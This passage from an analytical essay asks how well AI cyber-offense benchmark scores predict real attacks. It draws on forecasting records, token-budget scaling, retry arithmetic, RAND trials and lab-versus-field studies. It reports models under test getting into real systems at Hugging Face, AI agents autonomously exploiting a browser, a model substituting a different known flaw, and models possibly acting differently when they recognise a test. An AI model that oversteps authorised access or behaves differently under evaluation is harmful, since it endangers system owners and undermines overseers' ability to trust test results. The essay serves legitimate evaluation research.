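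Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 new challenges for these tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them, including six of the eight easy ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the model could not significantly help with high-impact attacks. That model is now obsolete, but the method doesn't depend on it. The method does require someone to judge how much money or time an attacker saves when a model solves 16% of attempts in a simulated environment, because a success rate doesn't measure those savings directly.

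SaferAI's approach, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe, makes that judgement explicit. It has nine models of attacks, each of which multiplies four quantities to get the expected damage per year:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

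Murray and colleagues first estimate all four for a world in which attackers use little or no AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then ask how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks (from Cybench and BountyBench) up to a given difficulty. For one of the nine attacks, nine security experts answered in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the others, language models stood in for the experts, and a human expert checked their answers for implausible values. Finally, they draw many random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total.

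Swanda, one of the co-authors, had previously joined Lukošiūtė in arguing that measuring capability does not measure risk. The four quantities cover most of what they said was missing. But the benchmark score is the only measurement of AI in the chain from model to damage. Experts estimated how that score relates to the chance of a successful attack. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, which means they were least sure about the most capable models.

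In seven of the nine cases, the models of late 2025 raised the estimated damage, and models that could solve every task would raise it significantly further. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. A newer problem is that models now score 100% on Cybench, so a better model would not change that half of the input.

### How well people have predicted the scores

If trends are the most reliable thing about benchmarks, forecasters should at least be able to predict future scores. Several groups forecast what the best Cybench score would be at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 82%.

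*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts benchmark scores from general ability. It uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, and then uses that rating to predict its benchmark score. When tested on past results from six general benchmarks, the method was typically off by about ten percentage points. For January 2026, it forecast a Cybench score of 66% with the best available harnesses and 55% with a simple one. The higher forecast was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low because the method ignored the growing amount of computation that models use while working on a task.

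The 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, which runs forecasting projects, did slightly worse. The best score was 35% when they made their forecasts, and their median prediction was 62%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies two likely mistakes from the reasons some of them gave. Some people assumed the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores because they would look dangerous.

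Even Dean's forecast was too cautious. Dean predicted that the best model inside any company would solve 80% of the tasks, with ten attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.5, a public model, solved on the first attempt about 82% of the tasks Anthropic ran. Dean also expected 100% by December 2026, and Mythos Preview reached that in the spring.

Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the expected pace, and that scores on a well-known programming benchmark had risen more slowly than predicted. Cybench was an exception, but one benchmark over one year is a small basis for trusting or distrusting forecasts of cyber scores in general.

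Forecasters in the same survey were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They predicted that three leading AI companies would have combined revenues of $16 billion, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. They also expected public concern about technology to rise about three times as high as it did. Because one forecast was too low and the other too high, adjusting both in the same direction would not have corrected them.

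### Smooth scores and sudden changes

The main objection to this view is that scores can rise smoothly for years while success in real attacks stays close to zero and then jumps. This could happen under DeepMind's own framework. If one stage of an attack takes most of the effort, a model that makes all the other stages easier changes little. Once a model can also do that stage, the effort needed for the whole attack drops sharply. Success in attacks with many steps can also jump, because small improvements in reliability at each step compound.

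RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes such a jump in test results. In 2025, novices given eight hours and a chatbot based on one of that August's best models still found the harder CTFs very difficult. In 2026, people without security expertise could solve all of these CTFs with an agent such as Claude Code. RAND also points out that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders. If both sides improve, scores can double without any change in how often attacks succeed.

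People who use trends can reply that they don't need real-world hacking to change smoothly. Peters writes that horizons are meant to provide "legibility", not a verdict on risk. A policymaker who knows that horizons double every five months can ask when models might manage an intrusion that takes an expert a day, and prepare beforehand. Peters cites two criminal or espionage campaigns from 2025 as evidence that the figures have some connection to real-world hacking. In both, models did much of the work but were still unreliable. That fits a short horizon, but two cases picked after the fact would probably fit many other accounts.

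The reply is reasonable, but it reduces the trend to a warning that a change is coming, with no date or size. AISI, which publishes some of the best trend data, likewise says its results don't show how the models would do against defended, real-world systems. A company with a threshold like Meta's for corporate networks can use the trend to decide when to start testing, but not to decide whether its model has crossed the threshold.

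## The view that benchmarks understate real capability

Some evaluators think benchmark scores show the least a model can do. A model that breaks into a test system even once is evidently able to, while one that fails might have succeeded with a longer attempt or a better harness. A determined attacker can spend more on a single target than evaluators do, build a better harness, try again after failing, and choose a weaker target than those in the tests.

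AI developers also say that their own results may understate capability. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the hacking-puzzle scores of its open model gpt-oss "likely represent lower bounds", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities". But a month before the system card, OpenAI had described testing its GPT-5.6 models at maximum reasoning effort as a way to get "an upper bound of capabilities". These descriptions are compatible if maximum effort shows the most a user can get by changing that setting alone, while a longer run or a different harness could get more.

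### Spending more on each attempt

The best evidence that benchmarks understate capability comes from tests with larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests from early 2026 in which AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI. Extra budget had rarely helped older models, which tended to get stuck early. Models released from November 2025 onwards could use 10 to 50 times the typical budget, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after between 10 and 50 million tokens.

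The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, each adding roughly five points. The next five points would take another 50 million tokens.

These sums are small for an attacker. An attempt with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluations are expensive because they repeat many tasks many times. Five attempts at each of the 71 puzzles in AISI's suite would cost about $3,550 per model at that average, and an attacker could spend the same amount on one target. Attackers would still want to limit the budget for each attempt, though. Irregular calculates the cost per success by dividing the total cost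 of all attempts by the number of successes. On hard tasks, this figure fell as the budget grew, then rose because the extra tokens went to attempts that had already gone wrong.

A fixed token budget limits models most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that the tokens a task requires grow roughly in proportion to the time a human would need, from millions for an hour of work to billions for a week. No model completed the 32-step range with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% time horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14. The longest task in that suite took 12 hours as of May, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

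The larger budget also made the trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year. The same change would shorten AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months to about three months. This is a problem for people who trust a score's growth rate but not its level, because the rate also depends on the budget.

Scores do not always keep rising with more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models were still improving on AISI's puzzles when they reached the 50-million-token limit. On the 32-step range, only three of five were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one. Once a score has levelled off, more tokens in the same harness would add little, though a different harness could still raise it. AISI thinks extra effort helps most where an agent can check its own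 work, and so more with exploiting flaws than with finding them in source code.

The effect of the harness is harder to measure, and AISI could not fully separate it from the model's ability. AISI mostly used simple harnesses, so its figures are conservative. Booz Allen says attack harnesses can "dramatically amplify" what models can do. But a typical criminal may have a worse harness than OpenAI or AISI, and so may never match the evaluators' score. Spending more on tokens can make up for some of this. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results on AISI's ranges by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

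### Trying again

Many benchmarks count only the first attempt, while an attacker can make several. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model with a 3% chance of breaking in on each attempt would look almost harmless on a benchmark that counts only the first attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, it would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of getting in at least once.

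But a model would also average 3% if it always succeeded on 3% of targets and always failed on the rest. Retrying a target would then not help.

| | Every target falls 3% of the time | 3% of targets always fall |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt on one target | 3% | 3% |
| 50 attempts on one target | 78% | 3% |
| One attempt on each of 50 random targets | 78% | 78% |

A published average doesn't show which of these two cases applies. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to get into one particular company, but hardly matters to one who will take any victim, since spreading the attempts over many targets works in both cases.

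Most models are probably somewhere in between. If some targets are harder for a model than others, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds is lower than the 78% in the table. For example, a model with a 50% chance against 6% of targets and no chance against the others also averages 3% per attempt, but 50 attempts would raise its chance of success only to about 6%. A model's attempts may also not be independent, because it can make the same mistake every time.

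Readers can tell which case applies only if evaluators publish the results of repeated attempts on each task, as some do. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the early version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in three of ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five more would be about 83%. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on ten long attack scenarios and solved nine of them at least once. Repeated attempts evidently helped on some of the nine scenarios, but not on the tenth.

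*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures reach and reliability separately on AISI's puzzles. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts, and reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Newer models improved on both. Repeated attempts can make up for poor reliability, but they help much less with tasks outside a model's reach.

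On a fixed budget, running more attempts also means making each one shorter. On three benchmarks in mathematics and programming, splitting the budget into ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the success rate by only three to six percentage points, and some of the newest models did worse. The paper that reports these results did not test this on hacking tasks.

Failed attempts have a further cost if someone is watching. Suppose that each failure carries a 10% chance that the defenders notice and lock the attacker out for good. The chance of getting in before that happens is

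0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10) ≈ 24%

That is much less than 78%, however many times the attacker is willing to try. The 10% is invented, but AISI's ranges don't penalise alerts, which in effect sets it to zero. The true figure is close to zero when an attacker looks for flaws in their own copy of a program, because nobody else can see the failures. The arithmetic of repeated attempts therefore applies better to finding and exploiting flaws in software than to moving through a company's network.

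### Choosing a weaker target

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among attackers' advantages that they need only one success and can choose their targets, and among their disadvantages that they have to get through all of the defences. A benchmark average does not account for the choice of target. On FrontierCyber, which uses real products, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%. It solved none of the seven in the top category but 63% of the challenges that Irregular had rated easy, and the 63% is more relevant to an attacker who can pick targets.

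However, picking the easy products in advance may be difficult. Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but only 30% of the "medium" ones, so even Irregular's experts could not reliably predict which products it could hack.

FrontierCyber also tests models on current versions of products, while many organisations run old software with known flaws. RAND thinks it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many such systems "very soon, if not now". AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack at least small and weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. Models under test have already got into real systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and no benchmark score reflected this.

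### RAND's two studies

All of these results are for models working alone. AISI also commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people with limited skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of them could not use AI, and the other half could use models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges. Together, the chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

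AI made little measurable difference in the trial. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background, but its estimated effects on chain completion were generally not statistically significant. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either. With 157 people divided by both skill and access to AI, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of that half had to follow up at least three times.

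In RAND's follow-up from June 2026, AI agents solved all of the same challenges using Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Each challenge took the agents under an hour, compared with the eight hours allowed in the trial, and the total cost was less than $20. The operators gave simple instructions and stepped in only when a process hung.

The models in RAND's study were newer, worked as agents instead of answering questions in a chat, and did the hacking themselves instead of advising a person. At least these three things changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't prove that the trial understated what the 2025 models could do, because nobody ran those models as agents on the same challenges. RAND also noticed one model using progress that a different model had made on the same target, but that is unlikely to explain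 a difference this large.

The two studies do show how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. When Aguirre and colleagues published their trial in May 2026, tools that could solve all of its challenges were already on sale.

### A lower bound on one task

The main objection to the lower-bound view is that a score is a lower bound only for the task that produced it. A model that solves 60% of a set of puzzles can solve at least 60% of those puzzles, but its success rate on a harder task could still be zero. For example, the 2025 gpt-oss report called its puzzle scores lower bounds. OpenAI's models solved a fair number of the puzzles, but on five simulated networks, with 30 attempts at each, no model completed a scenario, even with hints.

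The bound can also fail on the original task if the model scores without using the skill being tested. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI believes exposure to old flaws may have inflated this score. In one case, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different known flaw and used that. This would help an attacker whose target was out of date, but it is weak evidence of how Astra would do against a flaw nobody has published. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor.

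In April 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, called Mythos Preview "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He inferred this from its apparent ability to find serious flaws in every major browser and operating system that Anthropic had tried. He later withdrew the claim in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, partly because a model that finds such flaws may still be unable to combine enough of them to break in.

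People who hold the lower-bound view can answer that failures on harder tasks are provisional too. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. But when OpenAI's staff had Astra attack a widely used browser, with up to 64 subagents and no expert advice, it broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12. The targets and budgets may have differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. However, OpenAI had to test Astra on a whole browser to learn this, because ExploitBench, on which Astra got a perfect score, covers only a browser's JavaScript engine.

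## How well laboratory results have predicted field results in economics and psychology

Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about whether results from simple, controlled settings hold in everyday life, and some have counted how often they do. They distinguish internal validity, meaning that an experiment shows what caused its result, from external validity, meaning that the result also holds in other settings. Laboratory experiments usually have high internal validity because the experimenter controls almost everything, but people doubt their external validity for the same reason, and this doubt also applies to cyber benchmarks.

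### How often laboratory effects hold up

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, compared the two settings across many topics at once. They searched four journals for meta-analyses, which combine many studies of the same question, and kept those that gave separate averages for laboratory and field studies. This left 38 pairs of effects. To put them on one scale, they expressed each effect as the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. On this scale 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Six of the pairs show how much the results varied:

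| Effect | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Brief observation of people predicts outcomes | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Anonymity makes people more aggressive | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| People work less hard in groups | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Violent media make people more aggressive | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Ingratiation earns better evaluations | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Men help more than women | −0.18 | 0.27 |

Across all 38 pairs, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73. Anderson and colleagues concluded that laboratory research had produced "truth, not triviality". But the correlation only measures whether larger laboratory effects go with larger field effects. It would be 1 even if every effect were a tenth as large in the field. Anderson and colleagues also note that they could only include topics with enough research for a meta-analysis, and that those are usually the successful ones.

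Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was almost the same, but it varied widely between branches of psychology. Laboratory results predicted field results much better in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, than in social psychology.

| Group of effects | Pairs | Correlation of laboratory and field | Changed sign in the field |
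|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial and organisational | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
| Personality | 22 | 0.83 | 5% |
| Social | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Large laboratory effects | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |
| Medium laboratory effects | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Small laboratory effects | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |

The table leaves out one pair that was an extreme outlier. Including it lowers the overall correlation to 0.64 and the social psychology correlation to 0.29, so the table's figures are less reliable than they appear.

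An effect that reverses in the field is worse than one that shrinks, because anyone who acts on the laboratory result does the opposite of what would help. Most of the reversals came from small effects, which social psychologists often study, and this explains part of their poor record. Mitchell could not explain the rest. Psychologists who study work may have a better record because they have always distrusted laboratory studies, or because they pick up findings that other people have already shown to be robust. Their record was still uneven, with a correlation between laboratory and field results of 0.97 for studies of organisational behaviour and 0.74 for studies of job performance and how employers evaluate it.

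Mitchell's data suggest that a single discount, like the one in Dean's forecast, is a poor way to correct benchmark scores. The average effect was about the same size in the laboratory and the field, so no discount was needed on average. But individual pairs differed by so much (a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with an average effect of 0.17) that the average is little help in predicting any one of them. Mitchell's fitted line suggests a correction that depends on the size of the effect. Measured as a correlation, a laboratory effect of 0.50 would be about 0.38 in the field, while one of 0.10 would be slightly larger, at about 0.13. Extreme results tend to move closer to the average when they are measured again, and there is no obvious reason why the best benchmark scores would be an exception.

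Political scientists and economists have reported similar figures. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reanalysed recent experiments that researchers had run in parallel in the lab and the field, and found a rank correlation of 0.73. They warn that researchers choose such pairs ad hoc, which may distort the result. The three estimates of about 0.7 provide only limited confirmation of each other, because Mitchell deliberately extended the work of Anderson and colleagues, and all three depend on which topics researchers chose to study in both settings.

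*Do Effect Sizes in Psychology Laboratory Experiments Mean Anything in Reality?* is much harsher, arguing that laboratory effect sizes don't reliably predict real ones and therefore don't matter. Mitchell's correlations suggest that this goes too far, at least for large effects. But how well a laboratory result predicts a real one can depend heavily on how closely the study resembles the real setting. Stereotype threat is the idea that people do worse on a test when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. According to *Unjustified Generalization*, the effect appears to shrink as studies become more like the high-stakes exams whose results it is supposed to explain.

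### What people can do and what they usually do

All of these studies concern effects, meaning how strongly one thing (such as anonymity or gender) is related to another (such as aggression). RAND's randomised trial of novices with and without AI also measured an effect. A benchmark score is more like an exam mark, because it records how well one model did on a set of tasks. The relevant evidence from psychology is therefore about whether people who do well on a test also do well at work.

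In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli compared how fast supermarket cashiers worked in a short test that they knew was timed with the speed that the stores' checkout systems recorded during ordinary shifts. The two speeds were only weakly related, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on ordinary shifts.

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli called the test result maximum performance and the everyday result typical performance. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, list three conditions that push people towards their maximum: they know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the task is short enough for them to keep concentrating. Almost everyone tries hard under these conditions, so differences in their results come mainly from ability. Differences in everyday results also come from how hard people try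 and how long they keep it up.

Klehe and Anderson tested this explanation on 138 students who spent 90 minutes looking up hardware prices on two retailers' websites, a task chosen partly because it was tedious. Under the maximum-performance condition, motivation rose, knowledge and skill predicted the results better than at other times, and the direction and level of effort predicted them less well. *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.42 between the two kinds of performance, so differences in maximum performance account for only about 18% (0.42 squared) of the variation in typical performance.

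Benchmarks more or less meet all three conditions for a test of maximum performance, but that doesn't mean models will do worse in ordinary use. A model doesn't get bored with repetitive work, and its effort is limited mostly by the token budget, the harness and its own refusals. The score from a test with a small token budget can therefore be lower than what a patient attacker would achieve with the model and higher than what a careless one would.

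The correlation for the cashiers was also low partly because the supermarkets had hired all of them for the same job. They probably differed less in ability than people in general do, and a narrow range of ability makes any test look less predictive. Models released between 2024 and 2026 vary so widely, from 10% to 100% on Cybench, that even a crude test would put most of them in roughly the right order. The cashier result is more relevant to comparisons among the few leading models at any one time, because the gaps between them are small.

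### The economists' dispute

Economists also argued about whether laboratory experiments on fairness and generosity predict behavior outside the laboratory. Many of these experiments use simple games with real money. In the dictator game, for example, one player receives $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger. Players often give away a substantial share, and economists took this as evidence that concern for others matters in markets too.

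Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, objected that people in a laboratory respond to much more than the money. They name five influences that can differ between the laboratory and the outside world:

- moral considerations
- how closely other people are watching
- the context of the decision
- who chooses to take part
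- how much is at stake

They put the core of the argument into a formula for how much person *i* values an action *a*:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the effect on the person's wealth, which depends on the stakes *v*. M is the moral gain or loss, which depends on *v* and also on social norms *n* and scrutiny *s*. In a laboratory, *s* is unusually high because the experimenter records everything. If the selfish choice is also frowned upon, the formula predicts a gap in a specific direction, with people more generous in the laboratory than in an anonymous market.

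Their main example comes from List's earlier study of sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, even though nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know about the experiment. There, price and quality were only weakly related, except when a buyer could have the card checked and might come back. Dealers who had turned down the laboratory session also seemed less generous at the show than participants, though there were too few of them to be sure.

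Results also depended on how long the study lasted and what choices people had. In one field experiment, workers who received an unexpected pay rise worked harder for a few hours and then no harder than anyone else. In some versions of the dictator game, players could take money from the stranger as well as give it, and they gave very little. An hour-long test with a fixed set of moves would have missed both results. Cyber benchmarks also restrict choices, but there the restriction can make a model seem less capable than it is. ExploitGym, for example, rejected flags that Mythos Preview had captured by using a flaw other than the intended one.

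Colin Camerer, another economist, published a reply, which *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024) summarises. He argued that experimenters mostly want to learn general principles about how people respond to incentives and rules, so their results don't have to match any single field setting. Experimenters choose features such as student volunteers and can change them. Camerer found that laboratory and field results usually agreed when researchers had matched the two settings closely. He treated the sports-card study as an exception and questioned the strength of its evidence.

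The point about general principles is fair, and Levitt and List themselves accept that generalising may not matter when an experiment tests a theory. But people who use cyber benchmarks want to know about particular targets, so that point doesn't help them. The point about close matching is more useful to them, because it suggests that when a result fails to generalise, there is often an identifiable cause that a better test could include.

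Matching laboratory conditions to the field may still not be enough to predict how individuals behave. Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez had the same people play several laboratory games, observed them in real situations where they could be generous, and asked about their past behaviour. In their 2019 paper, the games explained both the field behaviour and the past behaviour poorly. Levitt and List cite a similar result, in which people who had never given to certain charities gave them 60% of their money in a laboratory experiment.

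The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because many of Camerer's comparisons concern general patterns, while Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether a score predicts what a particular person does. An experiment can correctly show that scrutiny makes people in general more generous without helping to identify which people are generous. Benchmark users want to predict what a particular model will do, and predictions about individuals have the weaker record.

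List (2026) has since defended laboratory experiments in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, arguing that laboratory and field studies measure different things and that researchers need both. A different result in the field doesn't necessarily mean that the original was wrong. List cites an experiment that randomly assigned thousands of people to different research designs, all meant to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The choice of design added variation about 1.6 times as large as the average sampling error. Another analysis List cites found that differences in how studies were designed and analysed mattered more than differences in who took part, and that allowing for all of these differences roughly doubled the margins of error.

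The margins of error on cyber scores are probably too narrow for the same reason. They usually reflect the number of tasks and attempts, but not the choice of harness, budget or scoring rule. On ExploitBench, switching the harness turned one near miss by GPT-5.5 into a full exploit.

### Smaller effects at scale

Results can also look worse in the field because the published results overstated the effect. A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder letter or a simpler form. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials of nudges published in academic journals with 126 trials that two American "nudge units" ran for governments. The government trials covered 23 million people.

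Nudges in the journal trials raised the share of people who did what the organisation wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos had the complete record of the government trials, including the failures, whereas journals are more likely to publish trials that worked. Small trials make this bias worse because they usually need a large (and often lucky) result to be statistically significant. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, combined with small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences in the kinds of nudges tested.

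Bureaucratic management therefore explains little of the drop in the interventions' effects. Similarly, if an AI model performs worse in the field than on a benchmark, field conditions may not be the main reason.

A benchmark with a fixed list of tasks is less prone to selective reporting than a journal, because the evaluator counts failures as well as successes. But AI developers choose which benchmarks to report and which discoveries to showcase, and readers pay most attention to the top-scoring model. If several models are about equally good and each score contains some luck, the highest score will tend to overstate that model's ability. Repeating the test on new tasks of the same kind, before trying real targets, would show how much the score drops because of luck alone.

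### Reweighting a score

If a model does well on some kinds of targets and badly on others, its average depends on how many of each the benchmark contains. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when a researcher can correct for such differences. In the simplest case, the correction is

P*(success) = Σ P(success | type) × P*(type)

P(success | type) is the benchmark success rate on one type of target, and P*(type) is that type's share of the targets in the field. The asterisk marks field quantities. The rule is to multiply each type's success rate by its field share and add up the results.

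Here is an invented example with three types of targets and two models:

| Type of target | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds | Share of benchmark | Share of field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small program | 80% | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Ordinary web application | 30% | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| Large, hardened product | 2% | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| **Average in the benchmark** | **63.6%** | **55.0%** | | |
| **Average in the field** | **18.2%** | **27.0%** | | |

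For model A, the benchmark average is 0.70 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.05 × 2 = 63.6%, and the field average is 0.10 × 80 + 0.30 × 30 + 0.60 × 2 = 18.2%. Its success rate on each type of target is the same in both settings, so the whole drop comes from the different mix of targets. Model B does worse than model A on the benchmark but better in the field. The ranking of two models can thus reverse even if every success rate carries over perfectly. This is a problem for people who trust the ranking of models but not their scores.

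The rule has three practical difficulties, even in a case as tidy as this.

The benchmark has the least data on large, hardened products, the type that matters most in the field. If it has 100 tasks, only five are of this type. Suppose that model A fails all five. Its true success rate on such products could still be as high as about 45%, because a model with that rate would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. Its field average could then be anywhere from 17% to about 44%.

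Suppose that half of the real targets belong to a fourth type that the benchmark doesn't include, such as networks with active defenders. The rule requires a success rate for that type, which the benchmark doesn't provide. If the other half keeps the mix in the table, we can conclude only that model A's average success rate is between 9.1% (if it always fails on the fourth type) and 59.1% (if it always succeeds). Adding more tasks of the first three types would not narrow that range. Only a test on the fourth type, or a good theory of how it relates to the others, could do that.

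**Targets of the same type can differ in difficulty.** The rule assumes that a "large, hardened product" in the benchmark is as hard to break into as one in the field. That assumption fails if the benchmark gives the model a hint, or if the labels miss what makes a target difficult. Experts' labels may well miss it, as some of Irregular's difficulty ratings on FrontierCyber did.

The share of each kind of target in the field isn't fixed either. With model A, an attacker who picks only small programs would succeed 80% of the time, while one who has to break into a particular hardened product would succeed 2% of the time. The 18.2% rate applies to an attacker who picks targets at random, which few do.

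### METR's trials with software developers

The closest equivalent with AI is METR's trial of programming tools, published in July 2025. The models of the time did well on programming benchmarks, and METR tested whether they also saved experienced developers time on real work. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 tasks that needed doing anyway, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI.

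The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them about 20%, so a survey of the developers would have indicated a speedup when AI had slowed them down.

METR suggested several possible reasons, including the size of the projects, their unwritten quality standards, and how well the developers already knew the code. But the trial can't show that the benchmarks mismeasured the models, because a benchmark measures what a model does alone, while the trial measured how long a person takes with a model available, including time spent writing prompts and checking its output. Cyber evaluations can differ in the same way. RAND's agents, working alone, solved tasks that most people with a chatbot could not.

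METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable because the people who benefited most from AI were dropping out of the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for that reason. METR thought the true saving was probably larger than its estimate and decided to redesign the experiment.

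This is the self-selection that Levitt and List described, and it got worse because the tools had improved. The first trial's result went out of date in less than a year, though not because anyone found a mistake in it.

### Models as experimental subjects

List points out that people, unlike Marie Curie's radium, behave differently when they are being watched. AI models fall somewhere between the two, depending on what they are attacking.

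Attacks on software can be close to the radium case. If an evaluator installs the same version of a program with the same settings as a company uses, a flaw in the test copy is also in the company's copy, and an exploit that works on one should usually work on the other. Little generalisation is needed, and the critics' objections then apply to tests that simplify the program or point to the flaw. Networks that people defend are much more like a market, because defenders change their behaviour in response to what they notice, and the designers of a simulation have to guess how.

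Unlike psychologists, evaluators can also run exact copies of a model in both a simple test and a realistic one. This removes the problem of who volunteers, as long as the evaluator uses the same version of the model. The choice of targets raises a similar problem, however. Just as psychologists worry that students are unlike chief executives, cyber evaluators should worry that open-source programs with well-documented flaws are unlike what a criminal finds on a company's network.

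Awareness of being tested is harder to judge. People who know someone is watching usually behave better, so Levitt and List could predict which way the laboratory would bias the results. With models, even the direction is unclear. A model that recognises a test might refuse less because it takes the hacking to be harmless, in which case the test would overstate how useful the model is to an attacker. It might instead refuse more because it expects someone to check its behaviour, and the test would then understate that usefulness. Comparing runs with and without signs of a test could help, if the evaluator can hide those signs well enough.

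The biggest difference may be how much evidence is available. Mitchell could draw on decades of research into people, who for these purposes hardly changed over that time. A similar review of cyber benchmarks would need many models, each with a benchmark score and a measured success rate against production systems. There are only a few leading developers, their models share many training methods, and a newer model has usually appeared by the time someone has measured one in the field. A correlation based on five or six models could be high or low largely by chance.

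## Does success survive when the target is a large codebase?

Many cyber benchmarks give the model a few files or a hint about where the flaw is, but production code is much larger and comes without hints. The kernel of FreeBSD, a free operating system, has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. At about eight tokens a line, that is roughly 60 million tokens, or 60 times what most leading models can take in at once.

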